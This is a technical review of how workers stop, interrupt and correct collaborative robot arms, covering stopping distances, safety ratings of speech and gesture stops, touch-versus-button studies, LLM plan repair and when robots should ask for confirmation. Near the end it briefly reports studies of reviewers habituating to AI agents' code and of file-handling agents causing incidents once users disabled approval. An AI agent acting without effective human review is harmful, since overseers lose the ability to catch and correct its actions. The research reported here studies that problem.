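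| Way of stopping | Delay before braking | Distance at 0.25 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "stop" | 1.15 s | 30 cm | 135 cm |
| Open-palm gesture | 0.86 s | 23 cm | 106 cm |
| Button within reach | 0.55 s | 15 cm | 75 cm |
| Proximity sensor | 0.10 s | 4 cm | 30 cm |

The slower speed is the maximum that ISO 10218 allows for its "reduced speed" function. Even at that speed, an arm stopped by voice travels as far as one stopped by a sensor at 1 m/s. Better brakes would barely shorten the stopping distance after a spoken command, because at 1 m/s the arm covers 115 of the 135 centimetres before braking starts. Faster speech recognition would help more, but even if the software took only 0.2 seconds, the arm would still travel 105 centimetres. The prototype's small arm reaches 50 centimetres, so it could finish most movements before a spoken stop took effect.

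A stop prevents contact only if the gap between the arm and the person is larger than the stopping distance. If a kitting robot moves towards a worker at 25 centimetres per second from 60 centimetres away, a spoken stop can halt it with about 30 centimetres to spare. In joint assembly the gap may be only 10 centimetres, so the arm would have to move at less than about 9 centimetres per second for a spoken command to prevent contact, 17 for a button, or 50 for a sensor.

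At 0.25 m/s, the arm would cross that 10-centimetre gap in 0.4 seconds, while the worker was still saying the word. It would then press against the worker's hand for another three-quarters of a second before the spoken command made it brake. The command would only limit how long the contact lasted, so force limiting would have to prevent injury.

Each extra second a person takes to notice that the robot needs stopping adds 25 centimetres to its travel at the lower speed and a metre at the higher one. In the Yale experiment, people typically corrected the less competent robot about 0.7 seconds before the end of its motion. If they had started to say "stop" at that moment instead of pushing, the arm would have finished moving before the software recognised the word.

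The sensor figures also need correcting because the formula leaves out the person's movement. Safety calculations commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. An arm moving at 1 m/s takes half a second to respond and brake. In that time the arm travels 30 centimetres and the person could walk 80, so the sensor has to detect them at least 110 centimetres away. A zone that large is impractical when the worker has to hold or fasten the part in the gripper, so joint assembly usually depends on force limiting.

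### Why speech and gesture stops are rarely safety-rated

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines performance level d as an average of at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The upper limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Even level c, the default for an emergency stop, allows fewer than three per million hours.

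Recognition software has much higher error rates. The Nottingham Trent prototype classified 518 of 520 test samples correctly, an accuracy of 99.6%, and earlier gesture systems that the paper cites reached 91.3% and about 95%. Neither error involved the stop gesture, which the software recognised in all 104 samples.

That result is far from enough for a safety rating. With no misses in 104 independent samples, the true miss rate could be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the software misses fewer than one stop in a million, the researchers would need about three million samples without a miss. The samples also came from one person in one session, so other workers or different lighting could produce more errors.

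Performance levels are based on failures per hour, whereas accuracy is based on errors per attempt, so comparing them requires an assumption about how often people use the stop. Suppose a worker says "stop" once in every eight-hour shift and the software misses 1% of these commands. The stop then fails about once every 800 hours, a rate 1,250 times the upper limit for level d. The comparison is rough because the hourly limit mainly concerns faults in the control system, and speech software can miss a word even when every component is working.

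Another obstacle to stopping a robot by voice is that a failure can go undetected. If someone cuts a wire in the emergency stop circuit of a Universal Robots arm, the controller detects the fault and stops the arm. A broken microphone may produce only silence, as a working one does when nobody is speaking. Engineers can add a test signal to detect a broken microphone, but it will not reveal that a drill has drowned out a word.

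The prototype's software was designed to limit confidence in its predictions of the worker's hand movements until an eye tracker showed that the worker's gaze had settled. When the eye-tracking data stopped in two sessions, the software lifted the limit instead of keeping it in place. That may be acceptable in a research feature, but a safety function has to stop or slow the robot when data is missing.

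Features that reduce false alarms can also delay a genuine stop. When the fingertips move quickly, the prototype keeps using the last stable image of the hand to avoid misreading an unfinished gesture. A worker who throws up a hand in alarm could trigger this filter, and the software would miss the open palm until the hand slowed down. The 0.31 seconds in the calculation above does not include this delay.

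*Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration* states that its stop gesture is not a certified safety function, because it depends on an ordinary webcam and a control system without a safety rating. According to the paper, industrial use would require safety-rated sensors and controls, a certified emergency stop interface and a formal risk assessment. The stop function would also need redundancy and a way to detect its own faults. A manufacturer could try to meet these requirements for speech or gestures, but a button already meets them with much simpler parts.

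### Adding an uncertified stop to rated ones

An uncertified stop can still be useful if it supplements the safety-rated functions and never replaces them. A worker holding a bracket with both hands may say "stop" well before they could let go and reach a button. If the software misses the word, the button, sensors and force limits remain in place. The prototype works roughly this way: the arm's built-in collision detection stays active while the gesture software runs.

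This argument is sound only if the designer does not rely on the spoken stop for safety. The speed limits, sensor zones and position of the emergency button should be the same as they would be without it. If an integrator moves the button further away because workers can shout, the spoken stop has replaced part of a rated safety function. The software should only be able to request a stop, never to clear or delay one that a safety function has triggered.

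Workers may come to rely on the spoken stop even if the designer does not. Suppose someone says "stop", waits 1.15 seconds, realises that the arm is still moving, and then reaches for the button. At 0.25 m/s the arm travels 44 centimetres, compared with 15 if they had pressed the button first. At 1 m/s it travels 190 centimetres instead of 75. Training can reduce this risk by teaching people to press the button whenever they are in danger and can reach it, whether or not they also shout.

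It is unknown how often workers would make this mistake. The prototype's evaluation involved one operator and did not test a failed stop during a real emergency, so it cannot show whether a gesture makes people slower to use the button.

An uncertified function can also help by slowing the arm before anyone gives a command. The prototype includes a "soft emergency stop" that cuts the arm's speed limit by 90% for three seconds when the worker's pupils suddenly widen, a possible sign of alarm. If the arm has slowed from 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s, it travels about 12 centimetres before a spoken command stops it, instead of 135. But the eye tracker was faulty during the trials, so the researchers triggered the slowdown with a key. The trials showed that the arm slows when it receives the signal, but did not show that the system can detect alarm in a worker's eyes.

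## Choosing between buttons, touch, speech and gesture

The emergency stop has to be a button or another rated device, because speech and gesture software rarely meets the required failure limits. For other commands, the designer can choose a channel that suits the job. For example, a worker holding a bracket in place with both hands can't press a button, and speech is unreliable when the worker is running a drill.

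Brenter's TU Wien thesis, *Evaluating the Impact of Human-to-Robot Communication Channels on Human-Robot Task Takeovers* (2025), compares channels by whether they occupy the hands, how large an area they cover and how complex a message they can carry. Buttons and levers need a hand and mostly carry simple commands. A microphone leaves both hands free. A camera can also detect which object a worker is pointing at, but only within its field of view.

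| Channel | Hands | Eyes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | One free hand | Often leave the work to find the button | The button is out of reach |
| Touch on the arm | One free hand | Stay on the work | The arm is out of reach, or somebody bumps into it |
| Speech | None | Can stay on the work | Machine noise or other conversations |
| Gesture | Usually one free hand | Can stay on the work | Poor light, or something between the hand and the camera |

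By the earlier estimates, a button within reach also starts the brakes sooner than an open-palm gesture, which starts them sooner than a spoken "stop". A tap on the arm should take about as long as pressing a button at the same distance.

### Buttons against touch

Touching the arm could spare the worker from looking away, because the arm is usually next to the work. Gleeson, Currie and colleagues tested this in two experiments at the University of British Columbia, reported in *Tap and Push* (2015). Their software estimated the force of each contact without force sensors, from how hard the motors worked to hold the arm's position. A brief contact of at least 1.5 newtons, about the weight of a small apple, counted as a tap, while a push had to move the arm by at least 20 millimetres. The researchers limited the arm's force against a stationary hand to 0.8 newtons, so its own light collisions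 should not have registered as taps.

In the first experiment, 20 people worked with a small desktop arm that gave way easily when pushed. They placed four bolts in a board, and the arm touched each one to simulate tightening it, then moved to the next position. In some trials, participants had to skip a bolt, change the order or send the arm back to inspect a bolt again. Each person completed ten trials with buttons and ten with taps. A sideways tap sent the arm to a neighbouring bolt. A downward tap told a waiting arm to tighten a bolt, and paused or resumed a motion already under way.

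In the second experiment, 23 people used a stiffer metal arm with a reach of about a metre. One task had six bolts in a random order, and the arm no longer moved on by itself, so participants sent it to the next bolt by pushing it or pressing buttons. In the other task, they guided the tip of the arm into four plastic cups, either by tapping the arm downwards to release it and then moving it by hand, or by using buttons to move it in steps of 3 millimetres. Participants made five attempts under each condition, and the researchers scored only the fifth, to measure how people performed after some practice.

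| Task | Faster channel | Time that person and robot worked at once | Preference on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bolts, small arm | Buttons, by 1.82 s when nothing varied | Buttons 46%, touch 41% when nothing varied | Buttons, by 0.6 points (p = 0.07) |
| Six bolts, large arm | Touch, by 3.35 s (about 10%) | Touch 33%, buttons 20% | Touch, by 0.48 points (p = 0.10) |
| Four cups, large arm | Touch, by 21.83 s (about 80%) | Not applicable | Touch, by 1.07 points (p < 0.001) |

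The preferences in both bolt tasks fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so they may be due to chance. In the first experiment, buttons were 3.61 seconds faster when participants had to inspect a bolt again. But when they had to skip a bolt or change the order, the closest the task came to correcting a robot's plan, neither channel was reliably faster.

Poor sensing probably explains part of the first result. The small arm wobbled, its sensor readings were noisy, and 45% of participants mentioned difficulties with touch commands. The arm also moved slowly enough to give people time to reach for the buttons. Half of the participants wore the buttons on a belt and half had them beside the workspace, but the placement made no measurable difference. With the larger arm, 23% complained about touch errors and 27% about confusion or other problems with the buttons.

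Both the arm and the tasks changed between the experiments, so it's impossible to tell which change reversed the result. The second experiment gives better evidence that the task matters, because the same people used the same arm for both tasks and the advantage of touch was much larger with the cups. However, each cup was about 30 millimetres from the arm's programmed position, so lining up the arm took at least ten button presses. The result is strong evidence for using touch to adjust a position, but weak evidence for using it to interrupt a motion, because interrupting takes only one press.

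People did not always prefer the faster method. In the second experiment, 78% of participants found it easier to concentrate with touch, but eight people preferred buttons for the six-bolt task, even though six of those eight were faster with touch. Some participants liked the familiarity of buttons, and two objected to the effort of pushing the arm.

Gleeson and colleagues did not measure how quickly people could halt a robot that was making a mistake, and some of their command mappings would be risky in an assembly job. In the first experiment, the "stop" button and an upward tap both sent the arm back to its home position, which is closer to a cancel than a halt and would pull the bracket away from a worker bolting it on. If a worker used the downward tap to pause the arm just as it finished moving, the tap could start the next action instead.

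### Taking over the robot's task

Brenter studied a different intervention, in which a person takes over a task the robot has already started. Participants pressed an on-screen button, touched the robot, or gave no explicit command and left the robot to infer the takeover from their actions.

The channel affected how fluent the collaboration felt, how likeable participants found the robot and how strong a bond they felt with it. It did not affect their trust in the robot, how intelligent or committed it seemed, or whether they felt they shared a goal with it. Brenter concludes that designers should choose channels that disrupt the worker's flow as little as possible. These findings are about perceptions, so they don't show which channel is fastest or causes the fewest errors.

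Inferring a takeover saves the worker from giving a command, but the inference can be wrong. A worker who reaches for the parts tray might be taking over the robot's step or just fetching a bolt. If the robot halts unnecessarily, the worker loses a few seconds. Inferring "continue" the same way would be much riskier, because a mistake would set the arm moving while the worker's hand was in the tray.

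### What people choose and what software recognises

People tend to speak to a robot if they believe it will understand them. In *Robot System Assistant (RoSA)*, Strazdas, Hintz and colleagues (2022) summarise their earlier Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden experimenter controlled a robot arm that participants believed was acting on its own. Participants could use speech, gestures, facial expressions and gaze to have the arm stack cubes and do similar tasks. Of the 36 participants, 97% used speech and 75% pointed. Most preferred to give the robot a whole task and let it plan the path.

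The hidden experimenter understood nearly all of people's instructions, so these percentages describe what people try when almost everything works. They also don't show that people prefer speech to buttons or touch, because Strazdas and colleagues don't list either as an option.

The researchers then replaced the experimenter with software and tested it with 11 people, five of whom had taken part in the earlier study. Participants had to say a wake word before each spoken command to make the software start listening. The software missed 33% of the wake words. When participants read test sentences aloud, its word error rate (wrong, missing and added words) was 28.6%. It misidentified the type of command in 27.3% of cases and made errors in 47.7% of the details, such as which cube to move.

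If the errors were independent, the software would detect the wake word and correctly identify the command type for only about 49% of commands (0.67 × 0.727). That would be a poor success rate even for "stop", which needs no further details. A correction such as "the short bracket" would succeed less often, because the software also has to identify the right object.

The speech software had particular trouble with short words, often cutting off or missing "yes" and single letters. This is a serious flaw if people use speech for confirmations. "Stop" is also short, but Strazdas and colleagues give no separate error rate for it. The software dates from around 2020, so a current model may well make fewer errors.

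The software in this system accepted the wake word only from someone who was facing the workstation and whose face it had identified, so using speech did not let the worker look elsewhere freely. Turning away for too long could block a spoken command. Poor light could too, because it sometimes made the software lose track of the person's face.

Pointing was more reliable, and the participant who finished the experiment fastest used only pointing. But the software ignored pointing while the robot was moving, because the arm could block the camera's view. So a worker could point to choose the next cube but not to interrupt a motion.

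The way the software calculated the pointing direction also affected how steady its estimate was. Strazdas and colleagues asked participants to hold their arm still and point at targets 2.5 metres away. The estimated position varied by an average of 3.88 centimetres when the software drew a line from the elbow through the hand, but by only 0.66 centimetres when the line started at the shoulder. That difference could decide whether the robot picks up the right bracket when two lie side by side. The figures measure only how much the estimate varied, so a steady estimate could still be off target.

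### Two gesture vocabularies

*Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* (Freire, Guerrero-Rosado and colleagues, 2024) describes a control system for taking apart computers, microwaves and other electronic waste. The system leaves out speech because hammering, cutting and grinding make recycling plants noisy and because workers wear protective equipment. Workers use gestures for quick commands and a tablet for more detailed choices.

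The tablet accepts input only at certain points, such as when the robot reports an error and offers to try again or let the worker take over. The worker can gesture at any time to stop the robot, tell it to resume or signal that the waste tray is full. The tablet shows which gesture the software has recognised, so the worker can catch recognition errors, but checking the screen means looking away from the work.

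The "stop" gesture sends the arm to its default pose instead of holding it in place. "Resume" makes it continue the interrupted action, so the system keeps the task state, as a halt should. Moving away may be useful if the worker needs access to a microwave on the bench, but it would be dangerous if the arm were supporting a part or if the worker's hand were in its path.

Ameur, Tabaa and colleagues (2026), in *Design and simulation of an interactive human robot disassembly system*, propose nine hand signs for a line that takes apart old phones. Each sign has a matching voice command:

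- "Good" and "bad" tell the robot whether it has sorted an item correctly.
- "Stop" and "continue" interrupt and resume the work.
- "I take" and "you take" assign a task to the person or the robot.
- "Finished" reports that the person has completed a task.
- "Pick tool 1" and "place tool 1" ask for a tool and report that the person has finished using it.

The command "continue" has two meanings. It normally resumes the work, but in one scenario the worker stops unscrewing a phone, steps away and says "continue" to make the robot do the unscrewing as well. After a halt, a worker who only wants the robot to resume its own step could accidentally make it start the worker's step. "You take" would be a safer command for handing over the work.

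Ameur and colleagues trained their gesture software on only four of the nine signs, using 317 images. It reached a precision of 84.8%, so about 15% of the signs it reported were wrong. Precision doesn't count missed signs, so this figure can't show how often the software would overlook a "stop". The Nottingham Trent prototype did much better, but only with one person's gestures.

The voice commands took 2.3 to 2.8 seconds to process, which Ameur and colleagues acknowledge can be too slow for time-critical commands. With the same reaction time, speaking time and braking as in the earlier calculation, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 75 to 88 centimetres before it stopped. The arm they chose reaches only 44 centimetres, so it could finish most movements before a spoken command stopped it.

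None of these projects provides error rates for commands in factory noise. Strazdas and colleagues tested RoSA in a laboratory, Ameur and colleagues relied on simulations and bench tests, and Freire and colleagues report no recognition rates. Excluding speech from a recycling plant is a sensible precaution, but it does not show how much noise a system can tolerate. A buyer would need to test the commands at the workstation with the machines running.

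### Missed commands and false ones

Recognition software can miss a command or detect one that nobody gave. Making it more sensitive reduces missed commands but usually increases false ones. The right sensitivity depends on the command, because a missed "stop" can injure someone, while a false one usually wastes a few seconds. The worker can repeat a missed "continue", but a false one may start the arm while somebody's hand is in the way.

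Let p be the probability that the worker really gave the command, C_miss the cost of missing it and C_false the cost of acting on it by mistake. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a "stop" is 99 times as bad as stopping by mistake, the robot should stop even when there is only a 1% chance that the worker said it. For "continue", if acting by mistake is 99 times as bad as missing the command, the robot should wait until it is 99% certain. The ratio is illustrative, and a recogniser's confidence score may not be an accurate probability. A stop can also be too sensitive, since workers may switch off a feature that keeps interrupting them for no reason.

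Similarly, the Nottingham Trent prototype accepts an open palm on less evidence than it requires for other gestures. A single sensitivity setting for every command would make "stop" too hard to trigger or "continue" too easy.

Combining speech and gesture can help with both "stop" and "continue" commands. Suppose the software for each misses 10% of stops, and the robot stops if it detects either signal. If the errors are independent, it would miss only 1% of stops when a worker shouts and raises a palm. Independence is plausible when noise causes the speech errors and poor light causes the gesture errors. For "continue", the robot could require both signals. This would make a false start less likely, but at the same error rates the robot would miss 19% of genuine commands, so a button would usually be simpler.

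### Matching channels to commands

No study described here compares all four channels for all five commands, so the choices below are based on both the experimental results and the consequences of each kind of error.

| Command | Most suitable channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Button, with speech or gesture as an extra | The button is fast and can be safety-rated; the extras help when it is out of reach |
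| Halt | Touch if the arm is within reach, otherwise speech or gesture | The worker can keep looking at the work, and a false halt costs little |
| Continue | Button | A deliberate press makes an accidental restart less likely |
| Confirm | Button or touchscreen | The screen can show what the worker is approving, and speech software may miss a short "yes" |
| Correct | Touch for a position; speech with pointing for a different object | Pushing is quick for fine adjustments, while words and pointing can identify a part |

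## Working out what the person means, and asking for confirmation

A robot can misunderstand a command even if its software recognises every word. "Stop" may mean that the arm has gone far enough or that it has picked up the wrong bracket. The meaning of "Put it over there" depends on what the arm is holding and where the worker is pointing. The software has to work out the meaning from the situation or ask the worker.

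### What people mean by "stop"

*Making Sense of Stop* (2021) analyses how people used the word "stop" with a small wheeled robot. Its dialogues come from *SCOUT* (2024), a collection of 278 conversations in which people gave spoken instructions to a robot exploring a distant building. They followed its progress on a map and in still pictures. The conversations were recorded in Wizard of Oz experiments, in which one hidden experimenter interpreted the instructions and typed the replies while another drove the robot with a joystick.

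The analysts classified 132 uses of "stop" by when the person said it and whether it began a repair. A repair is an attempt to fix an instruction that has gone wrong, either by changing part of it or by abandoning it and starting again.

| When the person said "stop" | No sign of a repair | Changes the instruction | Makes a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 38 | 0 | 0 |
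| While clarifying the instruction | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| While the robot was carrying it out | 59 | 7 | 5 |
| After the robot finished, before it reported back | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After the robot reported back | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In an original instruction, "stop" usually marks where a motion should end, as in "stop at wall", or separates two steps, and the robot would have stopped there anyway. The seven repairs during clarification are not commands to stop either. For example, when the robot asked how far to go, the person answered, "until I tell you to stop."

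Just over half of the uses (71) came while the robot was carrying out an instruction. In 59 of these, nothing suggested a misunderstanding, and the person often seemed to have spotted something more interesting. For example, one person interrupted a series of photographs to send the robot towards a red bucket visible in one of them. The other 12 began a repair. One person stopped a five-foot move straight ahead and told the robot to go five feet east instead. Another stopped a ten-foot move to ask whether the robot could see any shovels.

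The analysts call their counts rough because they had to infer each person's intention from what came next. *Multifloor Dialogue Structure* (Traum, 2022), a lecture on the same research, includes an example of this difficulty. Someone says "robot stop" on the way to a doorway and then asks for a photo. The annotation labels the "stop" as a correction, although the request for a photo doesn't correct anything.

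The proportions may also be different for a cobot. The robot in the study was slow and far away, so nobody had to stop it to protect their hands. A worker beside a robot arm probably says "stop" because of danger or a mistake more often than the study's participants did.

### Stop first, interpret afterwards

In all 71 mid-task cases, the person apparently wanted the current action to end, and only what they wanted to happen next varied. A robot can therefore stop moving as soon as it detects the word "stop" and work out the reason while it stands still. This rule is an inference from the counts, not a recommendation in *Making Sense of Stop*.

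The doorway example shows the delay that can result when interpretation comes first. The time stamps in Traum's transcript show about eight seconds between the spoken "robot stop" and the typed message relaying it to the driver. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel two metres in that time.

The robot should first halt without cancelling its task. The worker's next words can then determine what it does. *Making Sense of Stop* recommends comparing the new instruction with the interrupted one and combining information from both. "Stop. The short one" corrects the current step, while "Stop. Pass me the wrench" asks for something new, and the bracket step may still be pending. If the worker says nothing more, the arm should stay where it is.

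This rule will sometimes stop the arm unnecessarily, for example when a worker says "then stop at the tray" while the arm is still doing the previous step. But an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a delayed one.

If a worker says "stop" just after an assembly arm finishes an action, the arm should wait before starting its next step. The arm may be set to start that step automatically, and the worker may be trying to prevent it. Traum lists cancelling a future action among the meanings of "stop". For the search task, the analysts suggest that the robot can ignore a "stop" that comes just after an action, because the motion is already over.

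### Commands given in the middle of a plan

Once the arm is still, the software has to fit the worker's next command into a partly completed plan. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. The study, from Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge, used a simulated household robot that made coffee, collected objects and cleaned dishes.

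Four of the co-authors first trained by controlling the robot with its own programming commands. They then typed 484 instructions in ordinary English. GPT-4.1 turned each instruction into a plan, and the co-author who had typed it approved or corrected the result. They corrected 20% of the plans.

The researchers then used the 484 instructions to test GPT-5-mini and a small version of Qwen3, an open model. They avoided very large models, which they considered impractical for a robot that has to interpret every utterance. Each model received the instruction, the old plan with the status of each step, some solved examples from similar situations, and a list of relevant objects, including anything the robot was holding. A plan counted as correct only if its actions and objects exactly matched the reference plan, apart from redundant movements towards an object.

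With five selected examples, GPT-5-mini produced the correct plan for 67% of instructions and Qwen3 for 59%. Both did slightly worse with 40 randomly chosen examples. The overall figures hide large differences between situations:

| When the instruction came | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of a dialogue | 58% | 55% |
| After a plan had succeeded | 75% | 67% |
| After a plan had ended in failure | 70% | 62% |
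| Before the first action of a new plan | 64% | 42% |
| Mid-plan, after a successful action | 55% | 58% |
| Mid-plan, after a failed action | 42% | 33% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to interrupting a robot, and both models failed on many of these instructions. The data include fewer than 40 instructions of each kind, so the three-point difference between the models after a successful action is about one instruction. Opening instructions were also difficult, probably because many were broad requests such as "make coffee" that required a whole plan.

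A plan can be wrong even when the model interprets the words correctly. In one example from the data collection, a co-author told the robot to move an egg to the countertop. The robot picked up the egg and went to the countertop, but before it put the egg down, the co-author typed, "actually take it to the pot." GPT-4.1 correctly identified "it" as the egg and the pot as the new destination, but its plan was to pick up the egg and then place it in the pot. The egg was already in the gripper, so the co-author deleted the first action.

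If a physical arm's "pick up" routine begins by opening the gripper, this mistake would make the arm drop the egg. Conventional software could catch the error by rejecting any plan that picks up an object while the gripper is full.

Conventional software can also keep track of the steps that remain. If the user notices that the cup is dirty while the robot is making coffee, the new plan has to include washing the cup and then the remaining coffee-making steps. Stoyanchev and colleagues introduced two labels that let the model write "continue" instead of listing those steps again. One label resumes the old plan at the first action the robot has not attempted, and the other resumes it at the action that failed. The software then fills in the steps from its task state.

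With ten examples, the labels raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy after a successful action from 24% to 50%, and Qwen3's from 21% to 50%. After a failed action, GPT-5-mini improved from 33% to 42% and Qwen3 from 12% to 30%. The models apparently made many of their mistakes while reconstructing the rest of the plan, which can be retrieved exactly from a stored list.

An important limit of the study for cobots is that users could interrupt only between actions. The simulator paused after each action so that the user could choose whether to continue. A worker who sees the arm reaching for the long bracket will speak during the reach, when the action "pick up the bracket" has started but not finished. The software then needs data on where the arm is and whether the gripper has closed.

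The users also typed their instructions, which ruled out speech recognition errors, and they knew which actions the robot could perform. Ordinary workers might be harder to understand. But exact matching may have rejected some workable plans, and larger models might make fewer mistakes.

### Read-back, plan approval and questions

With error rates this high, a robot should often check its interpretation before it acts. It can repeat the command, show its plan for approval, or ask a question only when it is unsure.

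| Method | What the worker can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | Whether the robot has understood the request | A bad plan for the right request |
| Plan approval | The objects and the order of the steps | Errors that the worker overlooks |
| Question when unsure | The point in doubt | Errors the software makes with confidence |

The quickest way to confirm a request is to read it back. Traum gives the example of a waiter who repeats "one cheeseburger" after taking an order. The customer only has to speak if the waiter is wrong. Similarly, a cobot could say "short bracket" before it reaches for the tray.

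Read-back does not always reveal unnecessary actions. In the egg example, the robot told the user that it would take the egg to the pot, which was what the user wanted, but the unnecessary "pick up" appeared only in the list of actions.

Plan approval makes this kind of error visible, but the person still has to notice it. When Stoyanchev and colleagues rechecked their data, they found errors they had missed in plans for mid-task instructions. They had trained on the robot's action list, so a worker in the middle of an assembly would probably miss more.

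A robot that asks for confirmation only when it is unsure interrupts the worker less than one that confirms every instruction. Traum reports that 11% of exchanges in 60 of the search dialogues included a repair, counting an instruction and everything said while carrying it out as one exchange. Confirming every instruction would have been unnecessary most of the time. However, a person interpreted the instructions in that study, and software would probably need more repairs.

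*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) reports that robots do better when they ask about the specific difficulty than when they ask the person to reword the request. In one of Traum's examples, the robot has to face a doorway on its right. It says there is one door ahead and one behind, and asks which the person means. If it had only said "Please repeat", the person would probably have given the same ambiguous instruction.

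### When a question is worth asking

A question takes the worker's time, but so does a mistake. If p is the probability that the robot has misunderstood, the robot should ask when:

p × C_error > C_ask

Here C_error is the loss from acting on a misunderstanding and C_ask is the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the arm has the wrong bracket, and a question takes four seconds of the worker's time. Before bolting, swapping the bracket takes 20 seconds, so the expected time lost by acting is two seconds. That is less than the question would take, so the arm should carry on. Once the worker has bolted the bracket on, replacing it takes 120 seconds, and the expected loss rises to 12 seconds. The arm should ask just before it holds the bracket in place for bolting.

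These times are illustrative, and the calculation covers only lost time, not injury. The formula also assumes that the worker always gives a correct answer.

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) drop that last assumption. In their simulation, a robot that has failed at a task can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They count the effect of each choice in retries. The right repair counts as 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question counts as 3. The person gives the correct cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% and a wrong cause 5%.

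If q is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, the expected costs are:

- Act: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 11 = 11 − 10q
- Ask: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10q) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5q

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when q, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. At 80%, it should act, because the expected loss is 3 for acting and 4.8 for asking. With perfect answers, the threshold would be 0.70, so unreliable answers make questions less worthwhile. The penalty for the question itself matters even more. The threshold rises to 0.82 if that penalty is 1, and the robot should never ask if it is 10.

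### Robots that ask for help

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and found that they did not follow this logic. Three asked every time, whatever the stated penalty for asking, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low.

The models' stated confidence did not help in deciding when to ask. One model gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another gave 100, even when it answered that it could not determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on the model's measured accuracy. They tested fairly small models in simulation, so larger ones may judge their own reliability better.

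Asking improved accuracy when it happened. From images alone, the four models with usable data did no better than always guessing the most common cause, but with one answer from the simulated person they reached 70% to 81% accuracy. These answers named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the researchers described the same causes in everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another. Letting the worker choose from labelled options would avoid this problem.

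A robot should check its own sensors before interrupting anyone with a question, because sometimes it already has the answer. A simple classifier using force and gripper data identified the cause of a failed grasp with 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the best image classifier.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use a different rule, which makes the robot ask when more than one action remains plausible. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it asks which bowl the person means. The method has four steps:

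1. A language model proposes several possible actions and scores its confidence in each.
2. The software discards every action that scores below a threshold.
3. If one action remains, the robot carries it out.
4. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

The researchers use a statistical method called conformal prediction to set the threshold from about 400 labelled examples. They choose a target, such as 75% success, and set the threshold low enough that the correct action passes it at least that often. The target holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask more often.

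In 50 trials, a physical arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, about which the language model had only partial information. The arm succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. If each of the three food items took one step, the arm asked about 1.7 questions per trial for a gain of 36 percentage points. Asking would then be worthwhile if a failed trial is worse than having to answer about five questions.

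The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot doing routine assembly should need less help. Their guarantee also holds only if the person answers correctly and the robot identifies objects and carries out actions without error.

Another way to limit questions is to give the robot a budget for them. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated household robot that learns a person's routines over several days. The robot can ask about the person's general intention or about the specific task, but once the budget is used up, it has to act on its best guess. That may be acceptable for tidying a living room, but a cobot that is unsure where to put a part near someone's hands should stay halted.

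The robot generally gave more accurate help when it could ask questions. He and colleagues also score each method by dividing its accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60, while one that asks once at every step and is always right scores 0.50. The score counts all mistakes equally, so it would be a poor way to choose a robot for work where some mistakes are much worse than others.

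### Approving without looking

Frequent requests for confirmation may teach people to approve them without looking. If the worker notices only a fraction s of the robot's mistakes when asked, the robot should ask only when:

p × s × C_error > C_ask

In the bolting example, a question saves 12 seconds on average if the worker always notices the wrong bracket. If the worker notices it only a quarter of the time, the saving falls to three seconds, which is less than the four seconds the question takes. Asking more often could reduce the saving further by lowering s, the chance that the worker notices.

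The best evidence for this effect comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

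The reviewers may have approved more because the AI agents had improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and do not claim to have shown that habit caused the change. But comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose, which suggests they were checking less carefully.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about AI agents that work with computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

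Unlike someone using a coding agent, a worker with a cobot can often see the part in question, but after approving the right bracket 200 times, the worker may press "yes" before looking at the next one. Asking "short or long?" should work better than "Is this right?", because the worker has to know the answer and can't just approve out of habit. The models that Pathak and Krishna examined most closely tended instead to ask people to confirm the cause the models already favoured.

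Designers can also save questions for actions that are hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. An arm can usually put a bracket back in the tray easily, so a read-back is enough. Before drilling or gluing, the robot should ask a question that states what the arm is about to do and to which part. If nobody answers, the arm should stay halted, because the worker may not have noticed the question.

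## Halting a task and continuing it safely

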